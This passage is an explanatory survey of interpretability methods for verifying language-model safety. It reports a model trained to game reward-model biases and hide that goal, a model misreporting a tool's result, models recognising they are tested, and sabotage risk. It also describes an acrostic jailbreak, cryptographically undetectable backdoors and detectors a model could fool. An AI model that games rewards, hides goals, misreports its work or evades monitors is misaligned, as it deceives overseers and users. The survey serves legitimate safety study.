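Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much the model's loss, its average prediction error, rises when they remove the weight. The "utions" weight was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Across the model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but those of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

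They then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss:

| Virtual weights kept | Number left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | about 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | about 50 million | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.07 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 7% less probability on average. Removing most of the connections therefore makes its predictions only slightly worse, but the remaining description is still long. Even the last row has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters.

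A better filter probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights improved the model's predictions on average, so removing only interference would leave well over 100 million weights. Accepting some loss of accuracy would allow a much smaller set, because an estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% provide 99%. Turner and colleagues report that ERA and TWERA behave much like effectiveness, and conclude that progress depends on finding better units than the current features.

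Their measurements also show that reading only a feature's largest positive weights can be misleading. One feature responds to line breaks in repetitive blocks of code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. These weights turned out to be nearly irrelevant because position information arriving through attention cancelled them out. Some of the most helpful weights were negative. They came from other whitespace tokens and raised the amount of input those tokens need to turn the feature on.

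Researchers have not settled whether interference weights matter for safety. Olah and colleagues think alignment probably depends mainly on the genuine weights, since training didn't select the interference weights for any purpose. But they are not fully convinced, and they say the answer may determine whether global analysis is possible. Interference weights are still real connections in the model, and one hypothesis is that they help explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a neural network.

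### Training models with few connections

If a trained model has too many connections to read, one option is to train a model with few connections instead. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

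The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed level, replacing the removed parts with their average values. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models with the same overall prediction quality.

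One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. At the end of the string, an attention head attends to the detected mark and copies its type to the output. Unlike an attribution graph, this description includes why the head attends to that mark.

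A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, less than a single bracket among 20. If this description is right, the model should close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that it did, even with nothing removed from the model. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by adding an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

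These results are unusually good evidence for an explanation that extends beyond the inputs used to find it. The researchers used the circuit to predict where the model would fail, and it failed there. But the explanation covers only one narrow task. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues say the bracket circuit would probably be hard to trace without examples of the task, so even in these models the weights can't yet be read like a program.

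Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Another group has also found evidence that circuits extracted from weight-sparse models can be unfaithful.

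To learn about an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, as well as maps that translate between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a paired model only on a narrow, important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. This would take less compute, but any conclusion would be limited to that kind of text.

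### Splitting up the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition leaves the model as it is and divides its weights into parts. The largest demonstration so far is by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire and the research training programme MATS. They write each weight matrix W of a model as a sum of simple pieces:

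W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how much of the direction v is present in its input and writes that amount in the direction u. Many different sums of subcomponents give the same matrix, so the researchers train for one in which as few subcomponents as possible are necessary at any token. A second network predicts which subcomponents are necessary.

The method tests whether subcomponents are necessary by removing the supposedly unnecessary ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, and requiring the output to stay nearly the same each time. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removed all the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents together could treat both as unnecessary. Removing just one changes the output, so this method has to count both as part of the computation.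 There are too many combinations to try, so training uses random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

This requirement discourages the feature splitting that made the twelve "during" prompts hard to match. If the method divided one mechanism into five near-copies and marked only one as necessary, some tests would leave the other four switched on, and the output would be much too large. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half to four times the original number of available subcomponents, and the number regularly used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of features used grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size.

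The same requirement should make explanations of different prompts easier to combine. Suppose one prompt needs subcomponents 1 and 2, and another needs 2 and 3. A description that contains all three should work for both prompts, because including the subcomponent a prompt doesn't need makes no difference to it. Transcoder training does not ensure this.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They found roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use, an average of 205 of which were necessary at any token. The method also works on attention layers. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent tokens across several heads. The researchers calculated the strength of this interaction almost entirely from the weights, as a function of the distance between two tokens. The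 interaction strength is therefore close to a virtual weight for attention, which transcoder-based global weights leave out. Removing the first subcomponent of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, as expected.

Turner and colleagues point out that connections between subcomponents in different layers will contain interference too. The decomposition is also only approximate. When only the necessary subcomponents are switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

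In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The results of their harshest test suggest that it also needs to become more reliable. They searched for combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal would change the output the most, and measured the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when the output probabilities stay the same:

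| Steps of search | Change in the output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the output had almost nothing in common with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to improve on this, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable. Subcomponents outside the description contribute slightly, and including them all would make the description far longer just to cover extremely rare cases.

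This search changes the model's weights, not its input, so it shows that the parts left out can affect the model's behavior but not that any prompt would have the same effect. A description that ignores those parts could be accurate on nearly all text and still guarantee nothing about the rest.

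## Making a claim about all inputs

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nobody can check a claim about all inputs by testing each one. Researchers can instead test a random sample, check the model's parts, or try to prove or estimate how often it fails. They can also check each input as it arrives rather than try to settle the claim in advance.

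### Testing a random sample

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of prompts. The probability that n random prompts contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion prompts without a failure.

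The same arithmetic applies to mechanisms. If Patel and colleagues had found a step representing the state or country in all 100 of their graphs about capitals, that step could still be missing on up to 3% of such questions.

Wu and Hilton point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that sampling can't distinguish between very small probabilities. Whether a failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, any sample of practical size will almost certainly contain no failures. Both worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to work out a network's behaviour from its weights.

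The bound also holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and prompts drawn this way contain it once in 100,000 on average. A test of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the resulting bound of 0.03% is correct, since the true rate is 0.001%. If a new product then brings in users who write the phrase in 1% of their prompts, the failure rate for those users is 1%, more than 30 times the bound. An adversary who discovers the phrase can make the model fail every time by including it in every prompt.

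Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary prompts from 2026 would reveal the problem. Testers also have to recognize failures when they occur. ARC's *Competing with sampling* considers using an automated detector for catastrophic outputs, but warns that a model smarter than the detector could fool it.

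Knowing the mechanism can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only when an output meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if researchers can tell from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability separately, with roughly 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸.

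The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual prompts tend to produce all three, the probability of the catastrophe could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Ruling this out requires a complete account of how the conditions could be linked, which attribution graphs don't yet provide.

A partial account can still help testers choose which inputs to try. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, which a random sample might rarely include. One such mistake disproves the claim that the model never fails. If a targeted search finds no mistakes, it provides better evidence about the suspected mechanism than an equally large random sample would, but it doesn't help rule out failures from mechanisms nobody suspects.

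### Checking every feature

A list of features is much shorter than a list of inputs. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. If they accounted for everything the model could do on any prompt, checking them could support claims about prompts nobody has tried. Olah suggests that researchers could, in some sense, cover "all model behavior" by enumerating a complete set of features. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety.

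The aim would be to make a claim like the one Elhage and colleagues suggested, that features for deception play no part in certain circuits. Checking 30 million features at one minute each would take 500,000 hours. Olah hopes that features come in families, which would shorten the work. For example, some language models seem to have neurons for a particular word in a particular language, and someone who understood the pattern might not have to examine every combination of word and language. AI systems could also do the checking, but researchers would then have to trust those systems.

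A bigger problem is that current lists are incomplete. Even if every listed feature were harmless, the error nodes would still carry computation that nobody had checked.

The missing features are also likely to include the ones that matter most for a claim about all inputs. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when it reads a phrase that occurs once in 10 billion tokens. If a transcoder is trained on a billion tokens, there is a 90% chance that the phrase never appears in them, and then nothing in training would push the transcoder to learn a feature for it. Training on more text would help with this phrase but not with one 100 times rarer.

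It isn't even clear what a complete list of features would be. Few features of a large transcoder reappear after retraining, so two teams that each trained one on the same model could end up checking largely different lists. The addition study also found that feature labels can be wrong.

Finally, harmless features can combine to do harm. In the sales assistant example, one feature might represent the jacket's lack of waterproofing, another the sales target, and a third a reassuring tone. None of them is suspicious alone, but together they could produce the false answer "yes, fully waterproof". A researcher at ARC argues that a single neuron can't be deceptive, so a check that examined one neuron at a time would pass any model. He concludes that the parts must be both simple and unable to "conspire" with one another. Checking every pair of features would be impractical, because 30 million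 features form about 450 trillion pairs, and it could still miss the sales assistant's lie, which involves three features.

### Proving a bound

A proof can cover every input without running the model on every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a model's mechanism makes such a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers with one attention head and no MLP layers, each from a different random starting point, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

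Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this type, never returns a number higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one model, and the number it returns is a proven lower bound on that model's accuracy. The record is by far the longer part, so the length of a proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

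The simplest program runs the model on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but needs about 140 trillion operations, and the researchers found it feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof using what they had learned about the mechanism. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Because the head averages over what it attends to, the model can fail on a complicated sequence only if it also fails on a related simpler one. So the program only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). It can also calculate each number's contribution once and reuse it. The shorter proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly 4 million times fewer than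 the longer one, and shows that average accuracy is at least 95.31%.

Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so a program can treat them as a group and assume that the sequence contains the most harmful of them. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
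| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the last number's direct effect on the output | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the resulting error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

All six rows describe the same models, which are almost always right. The proven accuracy falls because a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever its explanation leaves out.

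For example, suppose the model is right whenever the sum of two quantities is positive. On one group of inputs the quantities are −3 and +4, and on the other they are +3 and −2. The sum is always +1, so the model is always right. A program that saves time by finding the minimum of each quantity separately gets −3 and −2. These add up to −5, so the program can't prove that the model is always right. The two minimums never occur on the same input, but the program can't rule that out because it doesn't track how the quantities are related.

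Gross and colleagues found that better explanations gave tighter bounds even when the proofs were equally long. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. The proven accuracy tended to be higher in models where this assumption was closer to the truth. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, including those found by other methods. Such grading could be useful even to people who don't need the guarantee.

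The most serious obstacle to proving claims about larger models is that small errors add up. When the researchers simplified each matrix in a chain separately, the worst-case error of the whole chain was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. Suppose a computation contains 100 errors of size 0.1 that point in random directions. They mostly cancel, so the total is typically around 1. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof must allow for the worst case, in which they all point the same way and add up to 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. A transcoder for a language model leaves an error at every layer and token position, so a proof based on its features would face the same problem.

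A model in this experiment has about 8,300 weights. Llama 3.1 8B is about a million times larger, and it also has the MLP and normalization layers that the experiment left out.

Even these proofs don't establish that a model never fails, which would require a proven accuracy of 100%. A proven accuracy of 95.31% allows mistakes on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and the models do fail on about 13,000 on average. A proof also needs a mathematical definition of failure. Outputting the wrong number is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of deceiving a user.

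### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimating the typical case, instead of proving something about the worst one, could get around compounding errors. ARC has worked on this approach, which it calls heuristic arguments, for several years. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a computation and treats the computation's parts as independent unless there is a reason not to. For the 100 small errors, it would estimate a total of around 1 instead of 10. If someone then discovered that the errors reinforce each other, the estimate would go up. A heuristic argument can therefore give a useful number where a proof gives none, but the number can be wrong.

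ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the structure of the computation, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The term has no formal definition. *Competing with sampling* illustrates it with a function that takes a string of n bits. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that the function's average output is 0, but it returns 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because it would include the hundred known results but keep the estimate of 0 for the other inputs, since nothing yet explains why they should also return 1.

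This is a strange way to learn about an ordinary function, but it makes more sense for a model that might behave well only on the inputs its developers test. A mechanistic estimate that such a model is safe can't be based on its good behaviour alone.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that would let a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The explanation might be as incomprehensible to people as the weights are, since an algorithm would read it. Researchers simplify attribution graphs, by contrast, until a person can follow them.

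**Rare outputs of small transformers.** Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on language models with one, two and four layers. Each estimator had to predict how often a given token would be the model's top prediction on random strings of tokens. They used eight kinds of strings, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which the researchers measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

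One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than normal, that input counts for a thousandth as much in the estimate.

The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations. In one version, the researchers recorded the final activation on each of 65,000 inputs, split each activation into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This gave more than 4 billion artificial activations, some of which could produce the rare token even if none of the recorded ones did. The estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent.

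Importance sampling and extrapolation both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling tended to do best. But importance sampling works only if the search finds an input that produces the output, and finding one may be the hardest part when a failure is well hidden. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't require such an input.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that combining the parts tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, probably because the parts aren't independent. Their own method also works with activations but approaches the event in stages. If an activation has to pass six thresholds in turn, and has a one in ten chance of passing each after passing those before it, the event has a probability of one in a million. Estimating six probabilities of one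 in ten is much easier than observing a one-in-a-million event. The result still depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real activations.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did better in the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two methods nearly tied in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. For a catastrophic failure, overestimating is usually safer than underestimating, so the less biased method isn't necessarily better.

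*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC's latest result, gives a method for estimating the average output of a simple network, made only of MLP layers, without running it. The method starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and uses the weights to calculate the same statistics for each layer in turn, up to the output.

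ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. It also sometimes estimated the probability of a rare event to within 30% when the event was 100 times too rare to detect by sampling with a similar amount of computation. The method often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize it for the hardware.

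This is the clearest evidence so far that analysing weights can beat sampling on rare events, but the networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, but again for random instances. Training creates the specific structure that makes a network useful or dangerous, and simple statistics can miss this structure. ARC hopes to record the structure as training creates it and supply it to the estimator, but that work is unfinished. ARC has also launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimates for random networks.

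The tiny trained networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* give an idea of how hard the trained case is. For a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, the researchers derived an error rate of about one in 13,000 from the weights with a handful of calculations. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. They understand some of its neurons but can't yet use that to produce a competitive estimate of its accuracy, which they say would be a major breakthrough.

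In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director puts the chance of achieving the organization's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He notes that nobody can currently use an analysis of how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve a given type of maths problem, so people have to run the model and count how often it succeeds.

If the approach worked for language models, it would give an estimated failure rate for a specified distribution of inputs. This is less than a claim about every input, but it would avoid the main weakness of sampling, because researchers could recalculate the estimate when users' prompts changed, without waiting for a failure. They would first have to describe the new distribution mathematically, which is an open problem for real conversations.

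### Checking each input as it arrives

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks a model one input at a time, so it doesn't require a claim about all inputs in advance. Researchers first work out why the model behaves well on a set of trusted inputs, then test whether the same explanation accounts for its output on each new input. If it doesn't, they can withhold the output or ask a person to review it. The developer has to show that the detector will flag answers the model gives for unusual reasons, rather than that the model never deceives anyone.

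Suppose the shop's assistant truthfully tells customers that another jacket is waterproof, and in the trusted conversations this answer comes from the product description. In a later conversation, the same answer, "yes, it's waterproof", comes from an instruction about sales targets. A filter that checks only the output might let this answer through, but a detector that follows the mechanism could flag it.

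Attribution graphs could in principle supply the usual explanation, but they leave the influence that traces back to error nodes unexplained. A detector that treated all unexplained influence as an anomaly would flag almost every input, while one that ignored it could miss a new mechanism for which the transcoder has no features.

The evidence from simpler detectors is mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors meant to flag inputs that differed substantially from those in the training environment. They tried many internal measurements and scoring methods on models with deliberate quirks. Some detectors were very good on some tasks, but none worked on all models and tasks. The researchers conclude that the technique may be useful when little is at stake, and that high-stakes use would probably require better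 detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

False alarms are likely to be a major problem. Suppose a model produces a billion outputs, 300 of them dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangerous ones while flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would catch 297 dangerous outputs and raise about a million false alarms, or some 3,400 for every dangerous output it caught. People would have to review them all, or the system would have to refuse about a million legitimate requests. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but would probably also let more dangerous outputs through.

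The detector also has to run on every input. Building an attribution graph for each reply would take far more computation than producing the reply. A practical detector would need a measurement that takes less computation and still distinguishes between mechanisms.

There is also a conceptual problem, because an unusual mechanism isn't necessarily a bad one. A model may use an unfamiliar combination of features because a user asks about an unfamiliar subject. Conversely, if the model was already deceiving people in the trusted conversations, deception is part of the usual explanation and the detector won't flag it. A solution would need a precise definition of getting the right result for the wrong reasons. The researcher at ARC says nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He says many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem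 aside while it works on explaining ordinary good performance.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Some limits would remain even with much better tools. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that someone who trains a model for others can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. The results depend on standard assumptions in cryptography, roughly that certain mathematical problems take too much computation to solve in practice.

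A dishonest developer can hide a rule in a model from testers who can only run it. The method uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Suppose a model approves loans, and its developer adds a rule that approves any application containing a valid signature. The developer can easily produce such applications. A tester without the key has no practical way to construct one, and random testing would almost certainly never produce one. This method works for any machine learning model.

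The other result is about testers who can also read the weights and the training data. For certain learning algorithms that use random features, a malicious developer can tamper with the randomness so that even these testers can't distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for those algorithms, which are much simpler than the ones used to train language models.

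The problem may be more general. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient test can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. The researcher at ARC points out that if someone scrambled a model's weights this way, the usual analysis of mechanisms would be hopeless in the worst case. This is one reason ARC wants to observe training and record each piece of structure as it appears, before anyone can hide it.

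These results rule out an efficient test that can reliably determine whether any given finished model contains a hidden trigger. They therefore rule out one ambitious version of the programme behind attribution graphs, in which an auditor certifies, from an untrusted developer's weights alone, that no input will cause dangerous behaviour.

But many narrower claims could still be true. A test that can't work on every model may still work on most of the models people train. A trigger that arises by accident, or that a less skilled attacker plants, may lack cryptographic protection. It is less clear what to expect of a model that learns to hide its own behaviour, because nobody designed the way it hides but training may have favoured one that is hard to detect.

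Someone could also prove that a particular model has no trigger if its structure is simple enough, or if its developer builds it to make a proof possible. Claims that a mechanism operates on a given prompt are unaffected, because they don't depend on what the model would do on other prompts. A developer might also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it, for example by retraining the model or altering inputs before the model reads them.

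Checking inputs as they arrive is also a different problem from the one in these proofs. An auditor who inspects a model in advance doesn't have the trigger, but a detector that runs alongside the model receives the trigger when someone uses it. The model then has to do something different from usual, which the detector might detect. A skilled attacker would also try to make that difference look ordinary.

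## Using these explanations to judge a model's safety

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though they can prove little about how it behaves across all inputs. Explanations of single prompts can still inform that decision if they reveal problems that ordinary testing misses. The clearest demonstration so far comes from a model that researchers deliberately gave a problem.

### A model trained to hide its goal

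Language models learn partly from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers in place of a person. Reward models have biases, and a language model that exploits them can earn high scores with bad answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit such biases. Its training text discussed an invented Oxford study of these biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of the biases but left others out.

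After training, the model acted on both kinds of bias, which suggests it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of habits. Training also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal the goal when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. One feature represented the biases from the invented study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only on passages about the study or the biases. The researchers then wrote 100 short questions and statements and gave each to the model twice, once as a user's message to an assistant and once as plain text. The feature was active in all 100 conversations but on only one of the plain texts. That text asked for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems.

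Five other features seemed related to the biases, though they were harder to interpret. They were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the plain texts.

To find out whether these features affected what the model wrote, the researchers built graphs for three odd answers. In one, the user asks for a one-line poem and the model adds a second poem about having written it. In another, the user asks about law schools, and the model ends its list by urging the user to call 911 if they witness a crime, or to vote. In the third, the user asks for the best ingredient to put in a soup and the model answers "Chocolate". The table shows what happened when the researchers suppressed the bias features:

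| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normally | With the bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a poem about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentions calling 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encourages voting | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Recommends chocolate for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The graph indicates that the hidden goal was only partly responsible for the mention of chocolate, which the last row alone doesn't show. The path from the bias features to "chocolate" was weak. Most of the support came from features for things like herbs, which have nothing to do with chocolate but promoted the word directly. Training had apparently built in a habit of mentioning chocolate in any conversation about recipes. The bias features made the difference on this prompt, but if a developer removed the goal, the model might still mention chocolate on others.

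Each of the three graphs shows that the bias features took part in one suspicious answer, which would also be true if the model represented the biases only when it had a chance to exploit them. The test on 100 conversations shows that at least one of these features is active regardless of the subject, and the plain-text controls show that the conversation format activates it. There were no exceptions in the 100 conversations, so the true rate of exceptions among short messages of this kind is probably below 3%. The test was also quick, because it required only measuring the activation of a known feature, without making new graphs.

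However, the researchers didn't suppress the feature in the 100 conversations, so the test shows only how often it is active, not how often it affects the model's output. On most subjects there may be no bias to exploit, and the feature may do nothing.

They also knew the model's goal in advance, and they had included the texts about the invented study in the transcoder's training data, which made the transcoder more likely to learn a feature for the study. An outside auditor might have neither advantage. Lindsey and colleagues raise a similar concern about their study of misleading written reasoning, which did not simulate a harder audit because they had a clear guess about the result.

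Marks and colleagues ran a blind audit of the same kind of model. Three of the four teams that were not told about the planted goal discovered it. These three used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The result shows that auditors can find a planted goal without knowing it in advance, but not that they would find it with attribution graphs.

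Lindsey and colleagues suggest inspecting the features and circuits tied to the conversation format, a search that doesn't depend on a guess. In this model, that search should find the bias feature, but the auditor would still have to recognize it as suspicious among many ordinary features, such as those for politeness and questions. If the transcoder had no feature for the goal, the search would miss it.

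### A refusal that came too late

Graphs can also help explain why a safeguard failed. In another case from the same paper, a user hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model spells out the word, starts to comply, and refuses only when it begins a new sentence.

In the graph for the first word of the reply, several groups of features each promote part of the spelling, but nothing combines them into a representation of a bomb. So the model had no reason to refuse until it had written the word. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that it then failed to connect the word with the request for instructions. When they activated a feature for making a bomb at that position, the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the word "bomb" never made refusal the most likely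 response.

In the graph for the eventual refusal, features that mark the start of a sentence played an important role. This led to the prediction that asking the model to write without punctuation would delay the refusal. The request did make the attack somewhat more effective.

Switching off the "new sentence" features mostly made the model refuse directly when attention patterns were frozen, but made it continue to comply when attention was free to respond. Someone who ran only the frozen version might conclude that suppressing these features makes the model safer, when it does the opposite in normal operation. Interventions meant to support a safety claim therefore need to be repeated with attention running normally.

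### What developers report

By 2026, Anthropic was using these methods on models it was about to release. It publishes a system card with each model, describing the model's abilities and the tests it went through. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reports one attribution graph in detail. The graph uses a weakly causal crosscoder, a different kind of sparse dictionary from the cross-layer transcoder.

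Automated tests found that when a tool returned a surprising result, the model sometimes claimed that it had returned the expected one. In the example Anthropic traced, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers considered whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

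The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem. When it wrote its report, attention to the tool's result promoted 492, but attention to its own earlier calculation promoted 491 more strongly. On this account, that stronger effect led the model to report the wrong source for the number.

Other tools complicated this explanation. The researchers applied an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to the tokens after "491", and it described the reply as deceptive. When they had the original model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote questions such as "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic concludes that the model did not insert the number to deceive but seemed to recognize afterwards that its report was misleading.

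This is a good use of a graph, because the explanation affects what a developer should do next. If a model confuses two sources of a number, the developer might train it to report tool results accurately, while a motive to deceive would raise concerns about its behaviour elsewhere. But the case covers one transcript, and Anthropic's account reports no intervention to check the graph. The graph supports the claim that a harmless mechanism contributed to this answer, but it can't rule out a deceptive one or establish that every false report of a tool result has the same cause.

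Anthropic's other uses covered more text but described the computation in less detail. For instance, researchers studied why earlier versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. They applied an activation oracle to five such conversations, one each with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the model represented the other language long before replying in it. This shows when the model inferred the language, but not which steps led from that inference to the reply.

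Researchers also monitored selected features during training. Features for awareness of being tested were active for genuine reasons on about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. The researchers used these features to find several kinds of training task that made the model suspicious.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is one of the main reasons to look inside it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested early versions of Opus 4.6, found no severe misalignment but declined to give a formal assessment. The model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much from its behaviour without substantial further experiments. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 also often recognized tests without saying so.

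The card nevertheless bases its overall verdict mainly on behaviour. It describes a low rate of misaligned behaviour, comparable to the previous model's, and states that Anthropic "experimented with" interpretability when investigating particular behaviours. In a separate risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the risk of sabotage by the model is "very low but not negligible". This is a much weaker claim than saying the model never commits sabotage, and it doesn't require ruling out every mechanism that could lead to sabotage.

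### From graphs to descriptions in words

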